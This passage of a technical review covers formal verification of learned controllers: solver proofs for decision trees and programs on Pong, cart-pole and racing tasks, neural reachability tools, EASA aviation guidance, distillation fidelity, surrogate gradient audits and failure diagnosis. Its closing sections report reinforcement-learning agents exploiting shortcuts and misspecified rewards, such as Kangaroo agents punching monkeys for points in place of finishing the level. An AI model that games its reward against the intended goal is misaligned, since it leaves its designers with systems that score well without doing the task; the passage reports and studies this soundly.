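The tree had 31 nodes and had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle moved back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the problem. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also fixed it, though that changes the game instead of the controller. After each fix, Z3 proved that the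 paddle never misses, and every check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it failed on others. Their proofs apply only to the tree, not to the network it imitates.

They had no model of the real Atari game's dynamics, so they could only prove a property of the policy itself. They chose robustness, which means that the action stays the same when every input changes by less than some amount. For each leaf of the tree with a different action, a solver finds the nearest state that leads to that leaf, and the smallest of these distances is the limit. With the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Robustness doesn't show that the action is a good one, since a controller that always moved the paddle up would be perfectly robust.

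The cart-pole proofs depended on stronger simplifications. A tree with one test and two leaves kept the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up. But the proof uses a linear approximation of the plant and covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step test run.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that it brings the pole back to upright and keeps it there. They failed at first because the property was false. Both the tree and the network earned the full reward, but the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so neither had learned to settle at upright. They then switched to a teacher from classical control theory, designed to be stable near upright, and extracted a three-node tree with a linear control law in each leaf.

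For that tree, they replaced the plant's equations with polynomials and then found a Lyapunov function in 3.9 seconds. The function guarantees a return to upright from any state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero, which for the pole angle is less than two degrees. The proof also uses only the leaf that applies near upright, so in effect it covers a single linear law, like the one for the pendulum.

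### A proof about a racing program

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, applied Z3 to a readable program. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a simple program and trains a neural network whose output is added to the program's commands as a correction. It then searches for a new program that imitates the program and network combined, and repeats the cycle.

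One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car and has the same form as the 2018 program described earlier. Its PID law aims for an engine speed of 0.45 when the car is within 0.011 of the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere. Z3 took 0.49 seconds to prove that the program has a kind of smoothness. If the engine-speed readings have changed by less than 0.003 in total over a short window, the accelerator command changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next.

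A reader can do part of this analysis by hand. When the car crosses the 0.011 boundary, the target drops by 0.06. The PID law multiplies the error by 3.54, so the drop alone shifts the command by about 0.21.

The property is modest because it involves no model of the car. A program that satisfies it could still crash while driving smoothly. Programs from the same method crashed in 4% to 16% of training runs, depending on the track. Verma and colleagues say their programs are easier to verify than neural policies, but they don't report a verification time for a neural policy.

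### Is readability what makes the proof possible?

The robustness test on Atari *Pong* is the most direct evidence in these experiments for choosing trees over networks. Bastani and colleagues tested both on the same five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and gave no answer on the fifth after an hour. Verifying the tree took under three seconds each time and gave a more precise result.

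Kohler and colleagues object that the tools for trees are very different software from the tools for networks, so we can learn little about the policies themselves from the times. Reluplex also dates from 2017, and the researchers had trained a separate network for the test.

Kohler and colleagues used a single tool to check linear policies and small neural networks, at most 16 units wide, for four simulated robots. For each robot, they generated 500 random queries about whether any state within given limits would lead to a command within given limits. An engineer could use such a query to check whether a spacecraft close to the ground could ever push itself towards the ground. The researchers reported times only for queries with the answer "no", because that answer rules out a danger.

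Policies with higher readability scores were faster to verify, and Kohler and colleagues describe the relationship as exponential. But the scores measure how long a policy takes to run and how many bytes it occupies, which would be linked to verification time even if no person could read any of the policies. Kohler and colleagues left out trees because they need different verification software, so the experiment can't show whether a tree is easier to verify than a network of similar size. The verification queries were also random and involved no plant.

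Structure and size probably explain most of the difference. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each region of its inputs, just as a tree is constant or linear within each leaf, but it can have far more regions. A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, while a network with 32 of these units could in principle have more than four billion on-off patterns, although many never occur. Larger trees also take longer to check. The 7,967-node *Pong* tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, more than ten times as long as the 769-node tree.

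A solver can handle both of those trees, though few people could read either in full. Some short, readable formulas are harder for a solver. Hein and colleagues' formula for a real cart-pole divides by a quantity that can reach zero, and Mitrai's reactor law contains exponentials, so neither fits the linear method that worked for toy *Pong*.

Paleja and colleagues argue that their trees can be verified in linear time, so that doubling the size of the problem roughly doubles the work. Their claim applies to the controller's behaviour for a given set of inputs. In a closed loop, the verifier must also follow the plant, and the number of possible paths can multiply at each step. A tree with 16 leaves allows up to 256 sequences of leaves over two steps and 65,536 over four. A solver can discard most of these, but a longer horizon still makes the problem harder, even when the controller is simple.

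Readability seems to have helped the researchers fix the controller after the toy *Pong* check. Z3 needed only the inequalities to find the counterexample, but the researchers had to understand the tree to see which action was wrong and where to add a test. With a network, they could have found the same kind of failure, but they would then have had to retrain it without knowing what else would change.

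### Proofs about neural controllers

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of only one way to verify the stability of a neural policy: divide the state space into small pieces and check each one. On cart-pole, this method took more than ten minutes to cover a region 10⁻¹⁵ times the size of the one where they had proved the decision tree stable.

Better methods appeared soon afterwards. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) certified a neural cart-pole controller for unlimited time. They looked for a range of measurements where the network's command stays within a known limit and any command within that limit keeps the next measurements in the range. A system that starts in the range therefore never leaves it.

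The calculation allows for disturbances at every step and for a stated amount of error in the plant model, so it covers a family of plants. This partly solves the problem of the wrong model, provided the engineer has a sound bound on the error. Wang and colleagues also built an attack that found closed-loop weaknesses that extensive random simulation had missed.

Most current tools compute which states the plant could reach over a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced one such tool, CLIPPER, which starts with a box of starting states. For each step, it calculates a new box that is guaranteed to contain every state the plant could reach, using linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and the plant's nonlinear equations. If the boxes avoid the unsafe states and one of them lies wholly inside the goal, the property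 holds.

The boxes are bigger than the true set of reachable states, so a box that touches an unsafe region may be a false alarm. CLIPPER then splits the problem, either by dividing a box or by treating a network unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, and checks each part again.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. Sampled runs indicated that the controller does not meet its specification in four of the problems, including a simple pendulum with two state variables. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the other eight. The table lists some of these results alongside the proofs for readable controllers.

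| Controller | Plant (state variables) | Property | Time covered | Seconds to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 31 nodes | Toy *Pong* (5) | Paddle never misses | Unlimited | Under 5 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Tree, 3 nodes | Cart-pole, linear model (4) | Pole stays up | 10 steps | 1.5 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Tree, 3 nodes, linear leaves | Cart-pole, polynomial model (4) | Returns to upright from a small region | Unlimited | 3.9 | Bastani and colleagues |
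| Racing program | None | Accelerator changes smoothly | One step | 0.49 | Verma and colleagues |
| Network | Adaptive cruise control (6) | Reaches goal, avoids unsafe states | 50 steps | 0.5 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Network | Attitude control (6) | Same | 30 steps | 3.5 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Network | Unicycle (4) | Same | 50 steps | 79.1 | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Network | Navigation, first problem (4) | Same | 30 steps | 865.1 | Akinwande and colleagues |
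| Network | Quadrotor (12) | Same | 50 steps | No proof | Akinwande and colleagues |

The times for networks are from CLIPPER, but another tool was faster on some problems. CORA, for example, needed 13.3 seconds for the unicycle and 265.1 seconds for the navigation problem. The 2018 and 2026 results also come from different hardware and software, so small differences in seconds mean little.

The table suggests that proofs can be practical for networks as well as readable controllers. Researchers have now proved properties of networks on plants with more state variables than cart-pole, over more steps, and sometimes in less than a second. Progress has also been fast. On the unicycle, a tool based on a 2022 method took about four and a half hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds. Readable controllers still have an advantage in the time covered, since the toy *Pong* and cart-pole stability proofs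 have no time limit, but Wang and colleagues' result shows that this advantage isn't exclusive to them.

None of the six tools produced a proof for the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, or for a spacecraft docking problem with only four. The number of state variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER performs poorly on the unicycle and navigation problems because the set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle turns, and upright boxes fit a rotating set badly. That difficulty comes from the plant's motion, so replacing the network with a formula would probably not remove it.

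*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use a leading network verifier to check Lyapunov functions and to check barrier functions, which mark a boundary that the plant can't cross into unsafe states. The verifier runs many checks in parallel on graphics processors. Its bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so engineers can train a controller to be easier to verify without making the policy readable.

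*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments on systems with up to 72 dimensions and on hardware. Its method trains neural models of the plant along with the controllers so that the calculated bounds stay tight, whereas the competition supplies fixed controllers and equations. A guarantee based on a learned model also depends on how well that model matches the real plant. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the most precise methods scale poorly, and tries to reduce the computation needed by also working backward from the goal.

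None of these experiments is a fair test of readability. A fair test would compare a tree, a formula and a network that perform equally well, using the same plant, property and verification tool.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Aviation is one of the fields where such proofs could matter most. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says applicants should have evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operating domain. That evidence includes defined requirements, verification, robustness tests, controls on the training data and monitoring after deployment. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system.

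EASA treats explainability as a separate theme from assurance. Users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, and the right level of explanation depends on the situation. In the paper, EASA asks for neither a readable policy nor a formal proof. It suggests that authorities ask, among other things, whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and a proof could help an applicant answer that question. The controller could be a tree or a network for this purpose, as long as the plant model and the property are right for the aircraft.

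A readable controller also might not spare an applicant from documenting how it was trained. EASA holds that a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A stability proof is equally valid whether the formula came from a textbook or a learning algorithm, but the applicant would still have to defend the plant model the proof relies on, which may itself come from data.

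EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. It proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety while allowing AI into more areas of aviation. The previous edition of the guidance, from March 2024, covered machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and left more advanced automation for later. In that edition, EASA listed the limits of human comprehension among the challenges of machine learning, along with robustness and unintended behaviour. It also observed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards AI built on explicit knowledge and logic. The 2026 conference paper still lists reinforcement learning among the emerging technologies to be discussed.

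## When the controller that was checked is not the one that runs

Bastani and colleagues' proof for toy *Pong* applies to their tree but not to the network it imitates. If an operator audits the tree and then runs the network, the audit applies to the network only to the extent that the two behave alike in the closed loop. Distillation alone doesn't guarantee that they do.

The operator can run the checked copy instead of the network and accept any loss of performance. Researchers can also convert the network into a decision tree that chooses the same action in every state, so that a proof about the tree holds for the network too. If neither is practical, they can measure how often and where the copy and the network disagree, and estimate how much the disagreements affect the property they care about.

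### Running the copy

*SINDy-RL* approximates a neural policy with a polynomial short enough to write down. The researchers first trained the neural policy to swing a pole up from below a cart and balance it. They then sampled states on and around the policy's trajectories, recorded its average command in each, and fitted the polynomial to those commands. The polynomial has at most 55 coefficients, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters. From 15 slightly different starting positions, it swung the pole up much as the network did.

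The same method worked less well on a cylinder that rotates to reduce its drag in a flow. The network cut drag by 8.7%, the polynomial by 3.7%. The network had learned to rotate the cylinder at full speed in either direction, switching abruptly across a thin band of states. A cubic polynomial cannot change that sharply, so it commanded weak rotation over a much wider band.

The researchers also fitted many polynomials to resampled data and mapped where their commands varied most. The network's runs settle into a repeating loop of states, and most of the training data came from that loop. The polynomial's run drifted into regions where the fits disagreed and then had difficulty reaching the loop. An operator who deployed this polynomial would be running the same controller the auditor had read, but would lose more than half of the drag reduction.

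In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced neural controllers with symbolic ones on a live 5G test network. The symbolic policies earned 78% of the neural policy's reward when dividing radio capacity among services, and 87% when handing phones over between cells. Their inputs are concepts that network operators already use, such as the load on the target cell.

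Even here, an auditor would have to check more than the formula, because a separate safety layer corrects commands that break known rules and replays an earlier, verified command when it estimates that the current state is risky. The neural policy also keeps learning, and the system keeps refitting the symbolic policy to the neural policy's decisions, so an engineer who approves the formula may need to review it again after the next update.

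Copies small enough to read can also imitate the original poorly. In *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) copied a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft with continuously adjustable thrusters. They measured fidelity, the share of test states in which the copy's action matches the original's. A tree with 16 leaves reached 60.1%. A set of 16 fuzzy rules, which blends several linear laws according to how well each fits the current state, reached 81.5%. A small neural network reached 96.8%, but it is no easier to read than the original.

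Araballi and colleagues also compared whole trajectories with a distance measure that allows for differences in timing. Two versions of the fuzzy rules had almost the same fidelity, 81.5% and 81.4%, but their average distances from the original's trajectories were 1.05 and 0.87. Evidently, copies that match the original about equally often can still differ in how closely they follow its trajectories.

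### Converting the network exactly

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, avoid imitation errors by building the tree from the network's weights instead of from examples. Their method applies to networks that choose among a fixed set of actions and use the on-off units described earlier, so every action's score is linear in the measurements once it is settled which units are on. The algorithm works down from the top of the tree:

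1. Look for a unit that is on for some of the measurements that can reach this branch and off for others. If there is one, split the branch at the point where the unit switches.
2. If every unit is settled, compare the scores of the actions. If more than one action can win, split the branch where two scores are equal.
3. If only one action can win, make the branch a leaf with that action.

The example network takes two measurements and has one hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit outputs the second measurement, x, if x is positive and zero otherwise. The three actions score 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's output. The tree first tests whether x is above zero, and chooses action 1 if it isn't. If it is, the tree tests whether x is above 0.001, and chooses action 3 if so and action 1 if not. Action 2 can never be chosen, which is easier to see in the tree than in the network's weights.

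Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input. They can therefore verify the tree and run the network, which is usually quicker to evaluate. They call their tree a soft decision tree, a type that can combine the outputs of several leaves, but theirs always follows a single path.

An exact tree can be very large. The algorithm skips branches that no measurement can reach, and the bound on the tree's size grows as a power of the network's width. But that power rises with the number of measurements and layers. With two hidden layers, doubling the width of both multiplies the bound by 16 for two measurements and by 256 for four.

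Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on small controllers for an underpowered car in a valley and for a cart-pole. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for the car, and up to twice as fast for the cart-pole. This comparison is fairer than those in the previous section because the tree and the network choose identical actions, and both were checked with the same solver, plant and property. The speedup therefore comes from how the problem is written for the solver. Encoding the network adds a variable for every hidden unit at every time step, while the tree's conditions are written directly in terms of the measurements.

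Even with the tree, the solver could not verify a whole cart-pole run of more than ten steps in one piece within 60,000 seconds. The researchers left broader comparisons with the leading verification tools for later work.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extended exact conversion to other kinds of network, including those that process images and sequences. Each test in their trees can combine many inputs, and they acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees instead to calculate how much each input contributes to the network's output. They also expect scaling problems with more complex networks.

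Even an exact conversion is exact only in ideal arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that a method sound for a network in ideal arithmetic may not be sound for the deployed network, because computers round their results. In the small example above, rounding could change the action when x is extremely close to 0.001.

### Measuring the disagreement in a team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) verified imperfect copies of neural networks and then tested whether the results held for the originals. The networks control a team of simulated drones, usually five, that has 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within range.

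Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions and trained a tree for each drone. Trees given only the drone's 14 raw measurements reached 78.2% fidelity. The researchers then designed 50 features for the trees to choose from. Fidelity rose to 89.4% with spatial features such as the distance to the nearest target, to 94.7% with features of the messages, and to 97.9% with features of the task, such as which targets the team had already captured. The maximum depth was 15 throughout, so the gain came from better inputs, not from allowing deeper trees.

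A computer can check these trees, but people could hardly read them, because each has about 1,800 internal nodes. The trees for a team of five contain about 9,000 tests. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to collision-prone leaves. Each part has 8 to 15 nodes, so an auditor who reads one sees less than 1% of a drone's tree.

The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. The randomness comes from the drones' starting positions and from a small chance, estimated from test data, that a drone takes a different action from the one in the tree. Modelling all five drones together would take too long, so PRISM calculates the probability of a collision for each of the ten pairs and adds the results. If the figure for each pair is correct, the sum can't understate the team's risk.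 But those figures depend on a statistical model of the other drones' behaviour, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. They failed the other two because the drones didn't capture all three targets often enough and didn't specialise in different roles often enough. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported results for six of the properties.

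| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured within 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | At least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

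The trees and networks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points on the three safety properties and by at most 4.4 points on any property. The networks did slightly better on all six, so the trees happened to give a cautious estimate of the networks' performance. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim this will always hold, and describe their results as empirical validation, not a conservative bound.

Their own error estimate shows why this caution is needed. For seven drones, they calculate that errors in the pairwise figures could total 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. They write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 points alone would exceed it. They suggest a more rigorous method that uses ranges of probabilities, but have not yet applied it. They expect it to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

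The evidence about the networks therefore comes mainly from the simulation, which an engineer could run without building any trees. The trees do let PRISM account for every starting position and chance event in its model, including rare ones that a simulation might miss. An engineer can also repeat the calculation for different starting positions without training new trees. But the fidelity figure comes from runs with random starts, and the trees might imitate the networks less well if, for example, all the drones started close together.

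### What 97.9% fidelity means over a run

A drone makes up to 200 decisions in a run, so at 97.9% fidelity the tree and the network would disagree up to about four times per drone. If the disagreements were independent, the chance of a 200-decision run without any would be 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%, so in almost every run of that length the network would do something at least once that the verified tree would not have done.

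Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound from this rate:

risk with the network ≤ risk with the tree + number of steps × disagreement rate.

The reasoning is that the tree and the network produce the same run until they first disagree, so their outcomes can differ only after a disagreement. With these numbers, the last term is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the collision risk, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To show by this argument that the risk is below 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be at most 0.0035% (a fidelity of at least 99.9965%). Their best tree, with about 4,200 internal nodes, reached 98.3%.

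The bound is weak because it treats every disagreement as if it caused a collision. In the pendulum example from the first section, the effect of an error depends on the state. Suppose a copy always commands 90% of the original torque. Near upright, this lowers k1 from 15 to an effective 13.5, which is still above 9.8, so the pendulum returns. At 20 degrees and moving outward at 0.5 radians per second, the original applies the motor's full 5 N·m and keeps the pendulum from falling. The copy applies 4.5 N·m, which is enough only at speeds below about 0.38 radians per second, so the pendulum falls. If most of the test states were near upright, the average error would be small even though the copy lets the pendulum fall from this second state.

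Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between the two controllers occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. They think this explains why the safety figures matched more closely than the target-capture figures, which depend on coordination.

Even 7% amounts to about 0.3 disagreements per drone over a full run, or 1.5 for a team of five. Since collisions occurred in only 0.2% to 0.3% of runs, most of these disagreements must also have been harmless, perhaps because both actions avoided the other drone. Farooq and Iqbal don't report how often drones come that close, so the 7% doesn't show whether the trees are more or less accurate there than elsewhere. A fidelity score that gave more weight to states where a wrong action does more harm, as VIPER does in training, would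 be more informative for an auditor.

A copy that controls the plant can also reach states the original never visited, as Verma and colleagues' racing programs did. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) argues that verification has to account for the feedback between policy and environment over time, and that testing responses to individual inputs is not enough.

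Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study copies trained only on recordings of the original controller. Earlier theory had shown that with a fixed set of actions, the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the run. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with continuous actions, such as torques, the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially, even if the plant is stable by itself and under the original controller. A deviation that grew by 5% per step, for example, would become about 17,000 times larger over 200 steps unless something stopped it.

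The proof uses pairs of plants that cannot be distinguished from the recordings alone. A copy that imitates the original well enough on the recorded states will destabilise one of the two. This is a worst-case result, and many plants tolerate more error in the copy. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple imitation works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. This supports the decision in *SINDy-RL* to sample around the network's trajectories as well as on them, although the cylinder example shows that this can still leave gaps. The result does not apply to VIPER, because it also learns from the copy's own runs.

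### Auditing a model of the plant

Engineers can make a similar mistake with a surrogate model, a learned model of the plant that stands in for a computationally demanding simulator. They usually test how accurately it predicts the plant's behavior. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (Kong and Fresca, 2026) shows that a model can pass this test almost perfectly and still produce a harmful controller.

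A controller for fluid flows can be trained using a surrogate model to estimate how the objective, such as drag, would change if the action changed slightly. This quantity is called the action gradient. Training uses it to adjust the controller in the direction expected to improve the objective, so an error in the gradient can move the controller in the wrong direction even if the predicted drag is accurate.

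Kong and Fresca's audit compares the surrogate's gradient with one measured in the full simulator. They run the simulator twice from the same state, once with the action slightly increased and once with it slightly decreased, and divide the difference in the objective by the difference in the action. They repeat this for states not used to fit the surrogate. To pass, the surrogate's gradients must have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the measured ones and the same sign at least 70% of the time. If there are several actuators, the median per-actuator correlation must also be at least 0.50. They fixed these thresholds in advance, but no theory links them to how well the final controller will work.

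In one test case, three cylinders in a flow rotate independently to reduce the drag and sideways force on the group. The first surrogate used nine numbers: the lift, drag and rotation of each cylinder. The objective is calculated from those same forces, so the surrogate's predictions of it correlated at 0.9996 with the true values. But its action gradient correlated at only 0.459 with the measured one. The nine numbers did not describe the wake behind the cylinders, which determines how the flow responds to a rotation. A second surrogate, which used the whole flow field, reached 0.936 on a fresh set of states and passed.

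Kong and Fresca then used each surrogate to build a control law of the same form, a linear map from the nine measurements to the three rotation rates. The law from the accepted surrogate improved the objective by 16.04%, while the law from the rejected one made it 18.04% worse. Although both laws are equally readable, an engineer who saw only their coefficients would have had little chance of telling which one was harmful. The gradient measurements exposed the problem before either law ran. The 72 comparisons that rejected the first surrogate needed only 144 simulator steps beyond the runs that supplied the states, whereas one training run of a standard reinforcement learning method took 120,320.

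But passing the audit only shows that the gradient is accurate near the states and actions where it was measured. Kong and Fresca fitted a gradient model for a chaotic one-dimensional system with eight actuators. The model passed the audit around a fixed reference action, and they used it to build two controllers. When they repeated the audit around the actions these controllers applied, the correlations were 0.049 and −0.018. The controllers' costs were 6.8 and 6.5 times that of a standard neural policy.

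A controller can fail an audit and still work well. Another controller, built under different conditions and moved to this system, also failed the audit around its own actions, with a correlation of −0.005. After a filter removed the noise from its sensor readings, its control cost was 74.92, close to the neural policy's 71.93. Kong and Fresca traced its earlier poor performance to sensor noise, but they could not explain why it worked despite the inaccurate gradient.

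Training can also fail when the gradient is accurate. For a single rotating cylinder, the surrogate's gradient had a correlation of 0.996 with the measured one. Training a neural policy through this surrogate without constraints still made the objective 0.52% worse, because the policy moved towards a rotation timing that the measurements did not support. When Kong and Fresca started the policy from a simple law fitted to the audited gradient and held it near that law early in training, it improved the objective by 3.33%. The simple law alone improved it by 3.83%. This law has two constants, one for the size of the rotation and one for its timing relative to the vortices the cylinder sheds.

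## Tracing a failure to its cause and testing the diagnosis by a repair

Kong and Fresca filtered out sensor noise and reran one of their controllers, which confirmed that the noise had been degrading its performance. Engineers generally diagnose closed-loop failures this way, by proposing a cause, changing that one thing and checking whether the failure goes away. Advocates of transparent controllers claim that a readable rule makes it easier to propose the right cause, because the engineer can see which part of the rule produced the bad command.

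### Replaying the decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Recover the log of measurements from before the failure, including any earlier readings that the controller stores.
2. Feed them to the rule and check that it produces the commands in the log.
3. Find the branch, term or constant that set the bad command.
4. Change one thing, rerun the closed loop from the same starting state, and see whether the failure happens again.

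An engineer working with a neural policy can also recover a log, replay it and rerun the plant. Readability mainly helps the engineer find the part of the rule that set the command.

If the replayed commands differ from the logged ones, the controller that ran is not the one written down. Bosio and Mueller's printed pendulum formula would fail this check because their code reverses the sign of the angle and the formula doesn't. If the commands match, the engineer knows what the rule did but not what a different command would have achieved, since every later measurement in the log depends on the original commands. Finding that out requires a rerun in a simulator or on the plant itself.

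Suppose the pendulum from the first section starts from rest at 40 degrees and falls. The log shows an angle of 0.70 radians and zero velocity, so only the angle term contributes, and the law commands about 10.5 N·m towards upright. The motor can deliver only 5 N·m, while gravity exerts 9.81·sin(40°), or about 6.3 N·m, in the opposite direction, so the pendulum accelerates away from upright.

The motor's torque limit caused the fall. A motor that could deliver 7 N·m would bring the pendulum back with the original constants. The evidence for this diagnosis is the gap between the commanded and delivered torque, which is not visible in the control law. An engineer who looked only at the control law might decide that k1 is too small. But doubling k1 would raise the command to about 21 N·m while the motor still delivered 5 N·m, and the pendulum would fall the same way in the rerun.

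This diagnosis assumes that the pendulum has to go straight back up. A rule that let it fall and then pumped it up from below, as Bosio and Mueller's program does, could in principle get it upright with the 5 N·m motor. A successful repair shows that one change is enough to prevent the failure, but other changes might have worked too.

A repair can also reduce a symptom without removing its cause. If the angle sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the pendulum comes to rest leaning about 14 degrees the other way, where the motor's torque balances gravity. Doubling k1 cuts the lean to about 7 degrees but does not correct the sensor. Replaying the log would not reveal the fault, because the law responds correctly to the readings it receives. The engineer would need an independent measurement, such as a photograph of the pendulum.

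The table lists the main places where a fault can lie, with an example of each.

| Location of fault | Example | Evidence | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Angle reads 5 degrees too high | An independent measurement disagrees with the log | Recalibrate the sensor |
| Rule | Angle term has the wrong sign | Correct measurements lead to a push in the wrong direction | Reverse the sign |
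| Actuator | Motor stops at 5 N·m | Delivered torque is below the command | Fit a stronger motor |
| Plant model | Mass is 2 kg instead of 1 kg | The pendulum moves differently from the model under the same torque | Correct the mass and raise k1 above 19.6 |
| Objective | Reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height | The reward is high, but the pole never settles at upright | Change the reward and retrain |

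For faults outside the rule, a readable controller helps only indirectly, by letting the engineer calculate what a healthy loop would have done.

### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

In the Atari game *Pong*, a learned agent and a programmed opponent hit a ball back and forth, and each scores by getting the ball past the other's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions pass through readable stages. The agent receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as distances and speeds, and uses those relations to choose an action. A small neural network learns to make the choice, and the researchers then use VIPER to copy it into a decision tree.

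When the researchers followed one of the *Pong* agent's decisions through the tree, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and depended little on the ball. The agent still averaged 17.2 points out of a perfect 21, compared with 16.4 for an ordinary deep network trained on the screen images and 14.6 for a person.

They then examined the opponent and found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. An agent can therefore do well by lining up with the opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable signal. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a policy relies on a signal that happens to accompany the right one during training.

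To test the diagnosis, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the readable agents and the deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. This result is slightly ambiguous for the networks, because an image with a missing paddle is unlike anything in their training, and they could have failed just because it was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore built another version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This change should disrupt an agent that follows the opponent but not one that follows the ball.

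The repair was to remove the opponent from the agent's inputs and retrain it. The new agent could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. Its score in the ordinary game was 17.5, almost the same as before, so a test on that game would not have revealed the fault or the repair.

The repair also removed other inputs, including colours and predicted trajectories, and two redundant actions. Reliance on the opponent is still by far the most likely explanation, because the test changed only whether the opponent was visible. A different repair also seems to have worked. Agents trained with an added reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent.

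The researchers suspected the shortcut from reading the tree, but the test that confirmed it did not need a readable policy, and it exposed the same weakness in the deep networks. Earlier researchers had found a similar shortcut using networks alone. In the platform game *CoinRun*, the agent's target was a coin that always sat at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agents ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers had to think of this test themselves, whereas a tree that never tested the coin's position would have suggested it. Delfosse and colleagues describe the *Pong* shortcut as previously unknown, even though the game had been a standard test for about a decade.

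### When the reward is wrong

In some failures, the policy does what its reward encourages. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the baby, and the retrained agents completed the level.

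The agent gets the added reward for moving left on some floors and right on others, so the reward encodes much of the route. The result supports the diagnosis that the original reward caused the failure, but an agent might need new directions for a different level.

*Skiing* took two attempts. The player has to pass between pairs of flags, but the game rewards this only at the end of the run, when it is hard to tell which moves earned the reward. Both the deep networks and the unguided readable agents averaged −23,004, worse than random play at −17,098. The researchers first added an immediate reward based on the agent's horizontal distance from the two nearest flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there.

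With an added reward for speed, the average score then rose to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a person. The first repair had failed even though the diagnosis of a delayed reward was probably correct. A failed repair therefore doesn't rule out the diagnosed cause, because the repair may introduce a new fault.

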